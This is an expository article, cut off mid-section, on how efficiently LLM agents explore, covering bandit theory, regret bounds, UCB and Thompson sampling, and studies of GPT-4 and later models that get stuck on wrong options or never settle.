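# How efficiently large language model agents explore, and what their exploration failures cost when they act on their own

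## What efficient exploration means

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) is a program in which the model repeatedly chooses an action and sees its result before choosing the next. Such agents browse websites, write and test software, play games and plan experiments. Often the agent does not know beforehand which actions work, so it has to try some, and each trial uses up time, money or potential reward. Exploration means taking an action to learn from it, even if another action looks better at the moment. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best given what the agent already knows. An agent explores efficiently if it learns enough to act well while wasting few trials.

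The problem predates language models. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace it to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who worried about medical trials that keep assigning patients by a fixed plan while one drug is visibly doing worse. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied mice that had to turn left or right in a T-shaped maze without knowing where the food was. They also studied people, using a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown payoffs. They called the machine a "two-armed bandit", after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and the whole class of problems became known as bandit problems.

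### The loop around the model

A language model has no memory between one call and the next, so the prompt, the text it receives, must include whatever it needs to know about earlier rounds. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies this information. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses close to the simplest version of this setup. A system message describes the situation (for example, the model has to press one of five buttons or pick an advertisement to show), gives the number of rounds and specifies the form of the answer. A user message then lists what has happened so far. The model may first write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then names its choice. The harness reads the choice, draws a payoff, adds the result to the history and sends everything again, so each round takes one call.

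Even here, choices in the harness can change the result. The harness can give the model the history as a raw list of rounds, leaving it to do the bookkeeping, or it can calculate how often each button was pressed and its average reward. The harness also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's output. At temperature 0 the output is deterministic, so any variety in the agent's choices comes from the model itself, while at temperature 1 some of it may be noise. A score for GPT-4 on such a task therefore always reflects both the model and the particular harness.

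The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while the agent explores. The agent learns about the buttons from the history in its prompt, and it loses what it learned if the harness drops that history. This is in-context exploration, which is easy to confuse with exploration during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at many problems, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Varied attempts help there too, but what the model learns from them is stored in its weights.

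*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploration in training from in-context exploration by how each counts visits to states. In training, visits to a state add up over many episodes, whereas in-context exploration has to cover different states within a single trajectory. In the paper, a trajectory is one long chain of reasoning in which a model tests hypotheses in text. An agent's trajectory also includes actions with real results, and these have greater consequences than the reasoning does. One kind of exploration does not guarantee the other. A developer can use extensive exploration in training and still end up with a model that, given five unfamiliar buttons, presses the first one that gives a reward and ignores the rest.

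Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, argue that older results about exploration still apply to agents built from language models. However many models a designer combines, the resulting agent still has to learn by trial and error, so it faces the obstacles that reinforcement learning researchers have studied for decades: generalization, exploration, and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a later reward). The bandit problem isolates exploration from the other two.

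### Bandits and regret

In the standard version, there are $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds. Each arm $a$ has a fixed average reward $\mu(a)$ that the agent does not know. In round $t$, the agent picks an arm $a_t$ and sees only that arm's reward. In the simplest case, every reward is 0 or 1, and $\mu(a)$ is the probability that arm $a$ gives a reward of 1.

Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a player who has pulled each lever of a two-armed slot machine five times and has 20 pulls left. The left lever paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, an average of 4 dollars. The right lever paid 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 dollars, an average of 2 dollars. The player must decide whether to stay with the left lever or try the right one again in case its low average was bad luck, and if so, how many more times.

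To score the answer one needs a yardstick, and the usual one is regret. Write $\mu^{\star}$ for the average payoff of the best arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines the regret after $T$ rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^{\star}\, T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t),$$

which is what an agent would have earned on average by playing the best arm from the start, minus the average worth of the arms that it did play. The formula uses true averages, so a lucky payoff from a bad arm does not lower the regret. If $\Delta(a) = \mu^{\star} - \mu(a)$ is the gap between arm $a$ and the best arm, and $N_a(T)$ counts how often the agent picks arm $a$, the expected regret is also

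$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = \sum_{a} \Delta(a)\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

Regret therefore depends on how often the agent picks each inferior arm. If it keeps picking them at a steady rate indefinitely, regret grows in proportion to $T$, which theorists count as failure. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent has, in this sense, learned.

### Four rules for choosing

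The greedy algorithm tries each arm once. After that, it always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far and updates that average with the result. It never picks an arm in order to learn about it, so anything it learns is a side effect of seeking reward.

Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ in each round and otherwise does what greedy would do. This fixes the worst failures, but with a fixed $\epsilon$ the random picks never stop. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Half of the random picks go to the worse arm, which loses an average of 0.01 per round, or 100 over 10,000 rounds, even if the agent identified the better arm long ago. Slivkins shows that shrinking $\epsilon$ roughly as $t^{-1/3}$ reduces the regret to the order of $t^{2/3}$, up to a factor that depends on the number of arms and a logarithm.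 He objects that the schedule ignores the observed rewards, so it spends as many trials on a clearly bad arm as on one whose value is still uncertain.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, lets the data decide where to explore. The classic version, UCB1, tries each arm once and from then on computes an index for every arm:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_t(a)}}$$

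Here $\bar{\mu}_t(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it. The algorithm plays the arm with the largest index. An arm can have a large index because its average reward is high or because the agent has rarely tried it, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to choose it. The second term shrinks each time the agent tries the arm and grows slowly, through $\ln t$, while the agent plays other arms. The agent therefore never stops trying any arm completely, but it tries bad arms at longer and longer intervals.

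Thompson sampling, which goes back to the 1933 article, works with beliefs instead of bonuses. For arms that pay 0 or 1 it keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown average. At the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures the belief is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$, a curve that peaks near the observed success rate and narrows as the trials add up. In each round the algorithm

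1. draws one random value for each arm from that arm's distribution,
2. plays the arm with the highest draw,
3. adds the new success or failure to that arm's count.

Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that this arm is the best one, given the results so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares it with greedy and epsilon-greedy algorithms in an example with three arms. The agent has tried two of them about a thousand times each, so its estimates of their average rewards, 0.6 and 0.4, are nearly certain. It has tried the third only a handful of times, so its estimate of about 0.4 is very uncertain. A greedy algorithm plays the 0.6 arm, probably for ever. Epsilon-greedy divides its experiments equally among the arms, so it keeps testing the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling plays the three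 arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it explores the third arm, which could still turn out to be the best, and almost never plays the second.

### One unlucky start

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a greedy agent tries each once. The better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average can fall towards 0.4 but never reach 0, because it includes one success. The agent therefore plays the worse arm in every remaining round and loses an expected 0.2 each time, or about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Choosing between the arms by coin toss would lose about 1,000.

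The figure of 0.16 is also a minimum. If both arms return 0 at first (probability 0.24) and greedy breaks ties at random, it switches between them until one returns a reward. With probability 0.4, that arm is the worse one and greedy gets stuck on it in the same way, which adds almost 0.10 to the figure.

UCB1 gets out of the same start quickly. Suppose the worse arm pays 0 in rounds 3 and 4:

| Round | Index of the better arm | Index of the worse arm | UCB1 plays |
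|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 1 + 1.48 = 2.48 | worse arm, which pays 0 |
| 4 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68 | worse arm, which pays 0 |
| 5 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | 0.33 + 1.04 = 1.37 | better arm |

In round 4, UCB1 scores the two arms almost equally. By round 5, the worse arm has had three trials and its bonus has shrunk, while the better arm's bonus has grown slightly, so UCB1 switches back to the better arm. Even if the worse arm gave a reward of 1 every time, UCB1 would switch back in round 7. Thompson sampling has no fixed round for switching back. In round 3 it picks the better arm with probability 1/6, and if the worse arm then gives a reward of 0 twice, that probability rises to 0.3 and then to 0.4.

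Greedy choice can succeed when the agent knows something in advance about how the arms' payoffs are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when it does. Suppose the agent knows that the two averages add up to 1. It can start just as badly and still recover, because after enough pulls its estimate for the worse arm settles near 0.4, which implies that the other arm pays 0.6 on average. Greedy choice succeeds in the long run exactly when learning the true average of any inferior arm is enough to show that the arm is inferior. Otherwise there is some chance, possibly very small, that the agent gets stuck forever on what the paper calls a decoy, so its expected regret grows linearly.

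They also remark that where greedy works, the problem is so easy that any reasonable algorithm works. The result matters for language models because they bring a great deal of prior knowledge to most tasks. That knowledge can substitute for exploration when it is correct, but it can supply the decoy when it is wrong.

### How low regret can go

Some exploration is unavoidable, and in 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much. Their bound needs a measure of how hard it is to tell two arms apart. For arms that pay 0 or 1 this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

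$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\bigl[\ln p - \ln q\bigr] + (1-p)\,\bigl[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\bigr],$$

which one can read as the evidence that an average trial yields against the hypothesis that an arm pays with probability $q$, when in truth it pays with probability $p$. The bound then says that, as $T$ grows,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{a:\,\Delta(a)>0} \frac{\Delta(a)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu(a),\mu^{\star})}.$$

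The statement applies to every algorithm that does reasonably well on all bandit problems, meaning that its regret always grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$. Without a condition like this, the statement would be false because, as Slivkins notes, an algorithm that always plays arm 1 has no regret on problems where arm 1 is best.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 rounds and five arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and four that do so with probability 0.4. The divergence kl(0.4, 0.6) is about 0.081. The agent needs roughly $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ units of evidence against each inferior arm, because a wrong conclusion would reduce its reward for thousands of rounds and so must be very unlikely. It therefore has to try each inferior arm about 9.2 / 0.081 ≈ 114 times, or some 454 times across all four. Each of these trials loses 0.2 in expected reward, for a total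 regret of about 91. An agent that picks arms at random spends 8,000 rounds on inferior arms and has a regret of 1,600.

A smaller gap between the arms increases the total loss. With averages of 0.55 and 0.45, each mistake loses half as much reward, but the agent needs four times as many trials to tell the arms apart, and the same calculation gives about 184.

An algorithm is therefore efficient, in an exact sense, if its regret grows like $\ln T$ with the smallest constant that the bound allows. Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence bounds and a rule that attains their limit in the long run, as Ren and Zhang (2024) recall in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*. According to Slivkins, a version of Thompson sampling comes arbitrarily close to that limit. UCB1's regret also grows logarithmically, but with a larger constant.

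The bound is asymptotic, so it does not set a minimum at short horizons. In the five-arm example, the leading term is 45 at $T = 100$, but an agent that picks at random for 100 rounds loses only 16. Random picking loses less than the leading term up to about 360 rounds.

In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) describe three phases in the growth of regret. At first no algorithm has enough data to tell the arms apart, so it draws them more or less evenly and regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows as differences between the arms become visible. In the last phase, regret grows logarithmically and new trials merely confirm what the agent already knows. An application with many arms may never reach this phase. In one of their simulations, with six arms that give a reward between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, the regret of Thompson sampling stays below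 the Lai–Robbins curve unless $T$ is extremely large.

Another bound holds at every horizon. For any algorithm, there is a bandit problem on which its regret is at least one twentieth of $\sqrt{KT}$ (or of $T$, if that is smaller). But this bound covers only the worst case, and it is loose. For five arms and 10,000 rounds, it is only about 11.

Experiments with language models are short because every round requires a call to the model. The theoretical minimum is of little use in such short runs, so it makes more sense to compare the model with actual algorithms on the same problem over the same number of rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared GPT-4 with UCB, Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm, and found that GPT-4 explored reliably in only one of their set-ups.

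### When the reward lies at the end of a long path

A bandit problem gives the agent immediate feedback on every action, but most tasks don't. An agent that repairs a program or searches a building passes through a series of situations, and its action in each one determines the next. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action in one state leads to the next, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent plays episodes of $H$ steps each, and Arumugam and Griffiths define its regret as its shortfall against the best possible policy, added up over all episodes.

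The DeepSea test problem shows how inefficient random exploration can be. An agent moves through an $N \times N$ grid, choosing between two actions at each step. Exactly one sequence of actions leads to the reward at the far end, and every other sequence earns no reward (*Delightful Exploration*, 2026). A purely greedy agent never finds the reward, because the zeros it has seen give it no reason to try the right sequence. An agent that chooses at random has a one-half chance of being right at each step, and it must get all $N$ steps right in the same episode. Its chance of success per episode is therefore $(1/2)^N$, so it needs about $2^N$ episodes on average. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts this at about a million episodes for $N = 20$ and $10^{15}$ for $N = 50$.

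Epsilon-greedy does no better. Its random deviations are independent of one another, and a lucky turn at step 3 doesn't help if step 4 undoes it. The problem requires deep exploration, which means choosing an action now because it leads to a place where the agent can learn something several steps later.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calculates how much this can reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose the agent knows the layout of the grid but not which action does what in each cell. If it always heads for the nearest cell on the path where it hasn't yet learned this, it learns about at least one more cell in every episode. It therefore learns the whole path in at most $N$ episodes, and in $(N+1)/2$ on average. For $N = 50$, the average is about 25 episodes, compared with $10^{15}$.

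Agents that must also learn the layout need more episodes, but still far fewer than $2^N$. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* reports about 5,200 episodes at $N = 20$ for a variant of Bootstrapped DQN, a method that keeps twenty separate estimates of each action's value. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a standard learning algorithm with no special exploration mechanism could not get past a depth of about 14 in 100,000 episodes. The paper's exploration method needed a number of episodes that grew roughly with the square of the depth, and at depth 250 it reached the goal within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs.

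Thompson sampling extends to such problems if the agent commits to one guess for a whole episode. At the start of the episode, the agent draws a complete guess about how its surroundings work, plans the best course for that guess, and follows the plan to the end before updating its beliefs. If the guess puts a reward behind ten closed doors, the agent opens all ten and finds out whether the reward is there. If it drew a new guess at every door, it would be liable to turn back halfway. This method is called posterior sampling, and Arumugam and Griffiths have had language models carry out its individual steps.

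## GPT-4 and the five buttons

An agent that cannot find the best of five buttons has little chance of finding a reward at the end of a fifty-step path, so a plain bandit is a sensible first test for a language model. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran one that much of the later work builds on. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. All three models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the study's method. *DORA Explorer* (2026), for example, which proposes a way to make models explore more, uses the same kind of bandit and counts the same kind of failure.

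The main problem used the same probabilities as the five-arm example in the previous section, 0.6 for the best button and 0.4 for the other four. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, a few lasted 200, and one set lasted 500. An easier version had four buttons, with a probability of 0.75 for the best and 0.25 for the others.

### Thirty-two prompts

A model's behaviour can change with the wording of its prompt, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five things, each with two options:

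- The story. The model presses coloured buttons, or it is a recommendation engine that picks advertisements.
- The framing. It is neutral or it hints at exploration. The advertisement version spells out that a good strategy has to balance exploration and exploitation. In the buttons version, the whole hint is that the prompt calls the model "a bandit algorithm".
- The history. The model gets a raw list of rounds, or a summary with the number of presses and the average reward for each button.
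- The answer. The model names one button, or it gives a probability for each button and the harness draws from those.
- The reasoning. The model answers at once, or it first thinks step by step in writing.

Together these changes give 2⁵ = 32 prompt designs. There was a reason to try each one. Websites commonly use bandit algorithms to recommend content, so the advertisements or the hint might lead the model to use what its training data contained about them. A summary removes the need for arithmetic. Asking for probabilities could help a model that can identify the right mix of choices but can't choose randomly.

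Varying the temperature as well brought the number of set-ups to 48 for GPT-3.5, and testing them all took about 200,000 calls. GPT-4 was slow and cost roughly ten times as much, so it was tested on the main problem with only ten set-ups, with ten runs each. It also often skipped the reasoning, so some of its prompts repeated the instruction to reason at the end.

### Why reward was a poor guide

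Ten runs of 100 rounds are too few to score an agent reliably by its reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescaled the reward so that always pressing an inferior button earns 0 on average and always pressing the best one earns 1. Over a thousand runs, the median was 0.40 for the greedy algorithm and 0.55 for UCB. If an agent finds the best button early in half of its runs on average and never finds it in the rest, its mean reward over ten runs has a standard error of about 0.18, which is larger than the 0.15 difference the experiment needs to detect. Most of that error comes from luck in how many of the ten runs are good.

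GPT-4's results show how misleading reward can be as a measure of exploration. With the most basic prompt, its median reward was 0.63, better than UCB's, even though in half of those runs it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. The runs that happened to settle on the best button early did very well because they rarely pressed the others.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for signs of trouble that show up in short runs. One is the suffix failure. A run of $T$ rounds has a suffix failure at round $t$ if the agent never chooses the best arm from round $t$ to the end. Over $N$ runs, the suffix failure frequency is

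$$\mathrm{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ never picks the best arm in rounds } t,\dots,T\},$$

and the figures below use $t = T/2$, so they count runs that ignored the best arm for the whole second half.

The other statistic catches agents that never settle. If $f_a(t,i)$ is the share of the first $t$ rounds in which run $i$ picked arm $a$, the rescaled minimum fraction is

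$$K\cdot\mathrm{MinFrac}(t) = K \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a f_a(t,i).$$

This measure equals 1 if the agent spreads its choices evenly. If the least-pressed of five buttons gets 8 of 100 presses, the measure equals 0.4. It should fall over time as a learning agent gives up on bad buttons.

The table gives both statistics for GPT-4 after 100 rounds, and the share of rounds in which the agent chose the arm with the best average so far. The study's UCB differs slightly from UCB1 because its bonus, $\sqrt{1/n}$, depends only on $n$, the number of times the agent has tried the arm.

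| Agent | Suffix failures | Rescaled minimum | Chose the leading arm | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| UCB | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answers with probabilities | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, summary only | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
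| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning, answers with probabilities | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning, with the closing reminder | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

### Stuck on the wrong button

With the basic prompt (buttons, no hint, raw history, immediate answer, temperature 0), GPT-4 had suffix failures in five of ten runs, about as often as the greedy algorithm. Raising the temperature to 1 changed little, with failures in four of ten runs. No single aid helped either. GPT-4 failed in five of ten runs with reasoning alone, six with the summary alone and seven with the hint alone, and differences this small mean little with only ten runs each.

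More rounds do not fix a suffix failure, for the same reason that the greedy algorithm never recovers from an unlucky start. If the agent has pressed the green button once and earned a reward of 0, its history gives it no reason to press green again, even though only another press could show that green is the best button.

The statistic shows only that the agent did not return to the best button before the run ended, so an agent that ignored it for 50 rounds might have come back in round 130. The 500-round test gave the agent more time to return. More than 60 percent of the 20 runs still had suffix failures, and over that length GPT-4's average reward did fall well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

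Two of GPT-4's set-ups failed in the opposite way. In both, the model answered with probabilities and never abandoned the best button or the bad ones. In further tests of 200 rounds with this kind of answer, the least popular button's share did not shrink over the run, and the model earned far less reward than the algorithms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a uniform-like failure. In such a run, the prompt already contains the information needed to choose well, but the model doesn't act on it.

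### The prompt that worked

One set-up avoided both failures. It used the buttons, the hint, the summary and step-by-step reasoning at temperature 0, and repeated the instruction to reason at the end of the prompt. GPT-4 switched buttons often, much as Thompson sampling does, and gradually moved towards the best one. Without the repeated instruction, the same prompt failed in three of ten runs, probably because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning.

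Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether the summary mattered by comparing 40 runs of the successful prompt, of 200 rounds each, with another 40 that used the raw history instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in 3 percent of the runs with the summary and 12 percent with the raw history, compared with 2 percent for UCB and 47 percent for greedy.

That is one run against five, which is weak evidence on its own, because if the two prompts were equally prone to failure, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Other results give it some support. With the raw history, GPT-4 stayed on single buttons for long stretches. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also report a result from Park and colleagues' *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), which used the same five-arm problem. GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded there only when the harness reweighted past rewards to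 correct for how often the model had chosen each arm. The summary was certainly not enough by itself, though. A model that received only the summary chose the leading button in 99 percent of rounds, so it was effectively following the greedy algorithm.

The same aids did not help the weaker models. With the hint, the summary and reasoning at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 17 of 20 runs and Llama 2 in all ten, a far higher rate than the greedy algorithm's. Both models had a rescaled minimum of 0.00. Greedy gets 0.05 just by trying every button once at the start, so in nearly every run these models must have left at least one button untouched for all 100 rounds.

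### Too greedy?

On the easy problem, GPT-4 looked greedy. With most prompts it chose the leading button in more than 90 percent of rounds, and it had no suffix failures, although each set-up got only three runs. But a greedy algorithm also does well on that problem, with a slightly higher median reward than UCB despite suffix failures in 19 percent of runs. A high score on an easy bandit is therefore poor evidence of exploration. This also explains an apparent contradiction in the early literature. GPT-4 did well in the SmartPlay benchmark of Wu and colleagues (2024), but that benchmark's bandit was easy, with two arms and a gap of 0.6.

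The explanation does not fit the hard problem, where GPT-4 with the basic prompt chose the leading button in only 52 percent of rounds, less often than UCB or Thompson sampling. It often chose other buttons but still failed to test the right one. It tended to press one button for many rounds in a row, apparently whether or not that button was ahead.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried to diagnose the problem from single decisions. They showed 50 histories of 30 rounds each to GPT-3.5 and to the algorithms, and recorded how often each chose the leading arm or the least-tried arm. The results depended heavily on where the histories came from. UCB itself chose the least-tried arm 46 percent of the time on histories from random play, but only 9 percent of the time on histories from UCB. By this test, GPT-3.5 chose too greedily with one of the four prompts and too evenly with another. With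 the other two it fell within the range of the good algorithms, although it failed with both in full runs. The study therefore shows that the models explored badly but does not establish a single cause.

### Tasks that nobody can summarize

Krishnamurthy and colleagues inferred from their one success that models would fail at complex tasks unless someone changed their training or added an algorithm. Five buttons can be summarized in ten numbers, a count and an average for each, but most real tasks have no such summary. Their example is contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some facts before each choice (who the customer is, say) and the best arm depends on those facts. If there are many contexts, each pairing of context and arm may occur only a few times, so a table of averages is hardly shorter than the raw history. A designer could fit a regression outside the model and put the result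 in the prompt, but would then be doing much of the learning for the agent.

This inference assumes that models cannot work from a raw history, which two members of the team later tested. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. For exploitation, they gave a model a finished history of rewards for five arms and asked it to pick the arm with the best average, which takes only reading and arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and they got worse as the history grew or the averages moved closer together. Part of what looked like bad exploration in 2024 was therefore a failure to work out the averages from the history. GPT-5-mini, added in a February 2026 revision, made no mistakes on the task.

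The GPT-5 models do have trouble with contextual bandits. In one of Harris and Slivkins's tests, two numbers on a screen determined the payoffs of two buttons, and a linear regression beat the models at naming the better button. The regression had an advantage because the payoffs were linear. In another test, the payoffs were not linear, the contexts were descriptions of things in a room, and the actions were things like eating the food or leaving. The regression found the best action only about 70 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 still did worse.

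Tools had mixed effects. With a Python interpreter, the older GPT-4 overtook GPT-5.2 on the numerical test because it could calculate instead of estimating. An agent with such a tool can make its own summary, which weakens the 2024 argument. But on the text-based test, GPT-4o with the interpreter had the worst score of any set-up. The hard part there was presumably deciding what to calculate.

In both tests, the history included every arm's reward in every round. The results therefore support the 2024 inference only for exploitation. They show that, without a summary, models up to GPT-5.2 make poor use of complicated data they already have. Neither test measured whether the models would have collected the right data themselves.

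### People, algorithms and later models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people as well as algorithms in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. They chose two psychology experiments whose original human data they could get, and gave the same tasks to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and to the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

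In the first experiment, 45 people played a two-armed bandit for ten rounds at a time. People chose the leading arm 89 percent of the time, UCB 91 percent and the models between 84 and 96 percent, and their total regret differed by about one wrong choice. Ten rounds with two arms is too easy a task to distinguish good explorers from bad ones. When Zhang and colleagues extended the task to 300 rounds, the differences grew, and the models with the most reasoning came close to UCB.

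To see how the agents explored, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula to their choices. The probability of choosing arm $k$ in round $t$ is

$$P(a_t = k) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl\{\beta\,\bigl[\,Q_k(t) + \varphi\, S_k(t) + \rho\,\mathbf{1}(a_{t-1}=k)\,\bigr]\bigr\},$$

where $Q_k$ is the agent's estimate of the arm's payoff and $S_k$ is its uncertainty about that estimate. A positive $\varphi$ draws the agent towards arms it knows little about, as the bonus in UCB does, and psychologists call this directed exploration. A low $\beta$ makes choices erratic, which they call random exploration. The last term, $\rho$, measures the habit of repeating the previous choice.

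People show both kinds of exploration. In the two-armed task, models without reasoning explored mostly at random. Asking them to think aloud, or letting the reasoning models think longer, generally raised $\varphi$ and made their choices less random. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect, so the improvement did not come from extra randomness in the output.

It is less certain how much exploration this amounts to. By this formula, o3-mini with high reasoning favored uncertain arms more than people did. A second formula measures how fast an agent's exploration declines. By that measure, o3-mini was among the agents that settle too early, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly settled at all. These extremes resemble the two failures of 2024.

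In the second, harder experiment, the payoffs of four arms drifted over 300 rounds, so an arm that started badly could later become the best. The 31 people had the lowest regret. Models without reasoning did much worse, but reasoning closed most of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level and beat the standard algorithms. Those algorithms assume fixed payoffs, so beating them is less impressive here than on an ordinary bandit. Even with reasoning, the models that Zhang and colleagues could fit showed almost no effective directed exploration in this task. For the models without built-in reasoning, $\varphi$ was negative even when they thought aloud, meaning they tended to avoid the arms they knew least about.

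Later models can match UCB if the bandit is easy enough. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, random strings as names, and a summarized history. (The next section covers the paper's main interest, meaningful names.) With no noise in the payoffs, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as UCB1, and Qwen3-32B had 0.15 to 0.16. OLMo-3.1, an open model of similar size to Qwen's, had between 0.29 and 0.47, depending on the story in the prompt. Without noise an agent needs to try each arm only once, so OLMo's result is stronger evidence of poor exploration than the other two results are of good exploration.

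*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of what reasoning improves. In its game, one of four buttons lights up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in some rounds, and then has to name the 90 percent button. Presses earn nothing and serve only to gather evidence, so Guiomar and colleagues could split a player's errors into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the player's own presses. The gap between that figure and the best achievable score is the loss from poor sampling, and the rest of the player's shortfall is the loss from poor inference.

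The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8 percent of games. People succeeded in about 61 percent, and the best models, including GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Several reasoning models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model chose its presses less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. These results, together with GPT-5 mini's perfect score in Harris and Slivkins's test, suggest that models have improved faster at using evidence than at deciding what evidence to collect. GPT-5 also explored too little in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), where the arms were other agents it could delegate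 a task to.

The newest models in these studies faced a harder problem than a plain bandit. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory with 160,000 candidate molecules and allowed each agent 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement could test a new candidate or repeat an old one, and the agent's score was the true quality of its final pick. On computer-generated data, simple scripted rules that made good picks used 24 to 38 percent of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14 percent, and all five models tested made a worse final pick than the simplest rule. The gap was modest (7.62 to 7.76 for the models and 7.87 for the rule, where the best candidate scores 8.76), and Karim and Keon had tuned the rule's number of repeats after the fact. On one of two real protein data sets, GPT-6.1 Sol picked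 a better candidate than the rule, but its lead was within the uncertainty.

Karim and Keon also gave the three models that repeated themselves most a running summary of the count, average and standard error of their measurements for each candidate. This summary, similar to the help GPT-4 had needed, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models, which suggests that they had trouble coming up with what to try next. However, all the models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so the experiment did not test the effect of more reasoning, the change that helped most in Zhang's and Guiomar's experiments.

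## Choices shaped by prior knowledge and first impressions

The options in a real task usually carry more information than five coloured buttons do. A language model can guess a good deal about a file from its name, or about a web link from its label, before opening it. A correct guess saves trials, but a wrong one is hard to correct because the agent has little reason to test an option that it already believes to be bad.

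### A game too large for blind search

In the video game Little Alchemy 2, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time to make new ones. Water and fire make steam, for example, which the player can then use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements, which form 259,560 possible pairs, but only 3,452 (1.3 percent) produce anything. All ten pairs of the four starting elements work, but the success rate of random pairing falls as the collection grows, so the player has to use what the elements' names mean to keep finding new ones.

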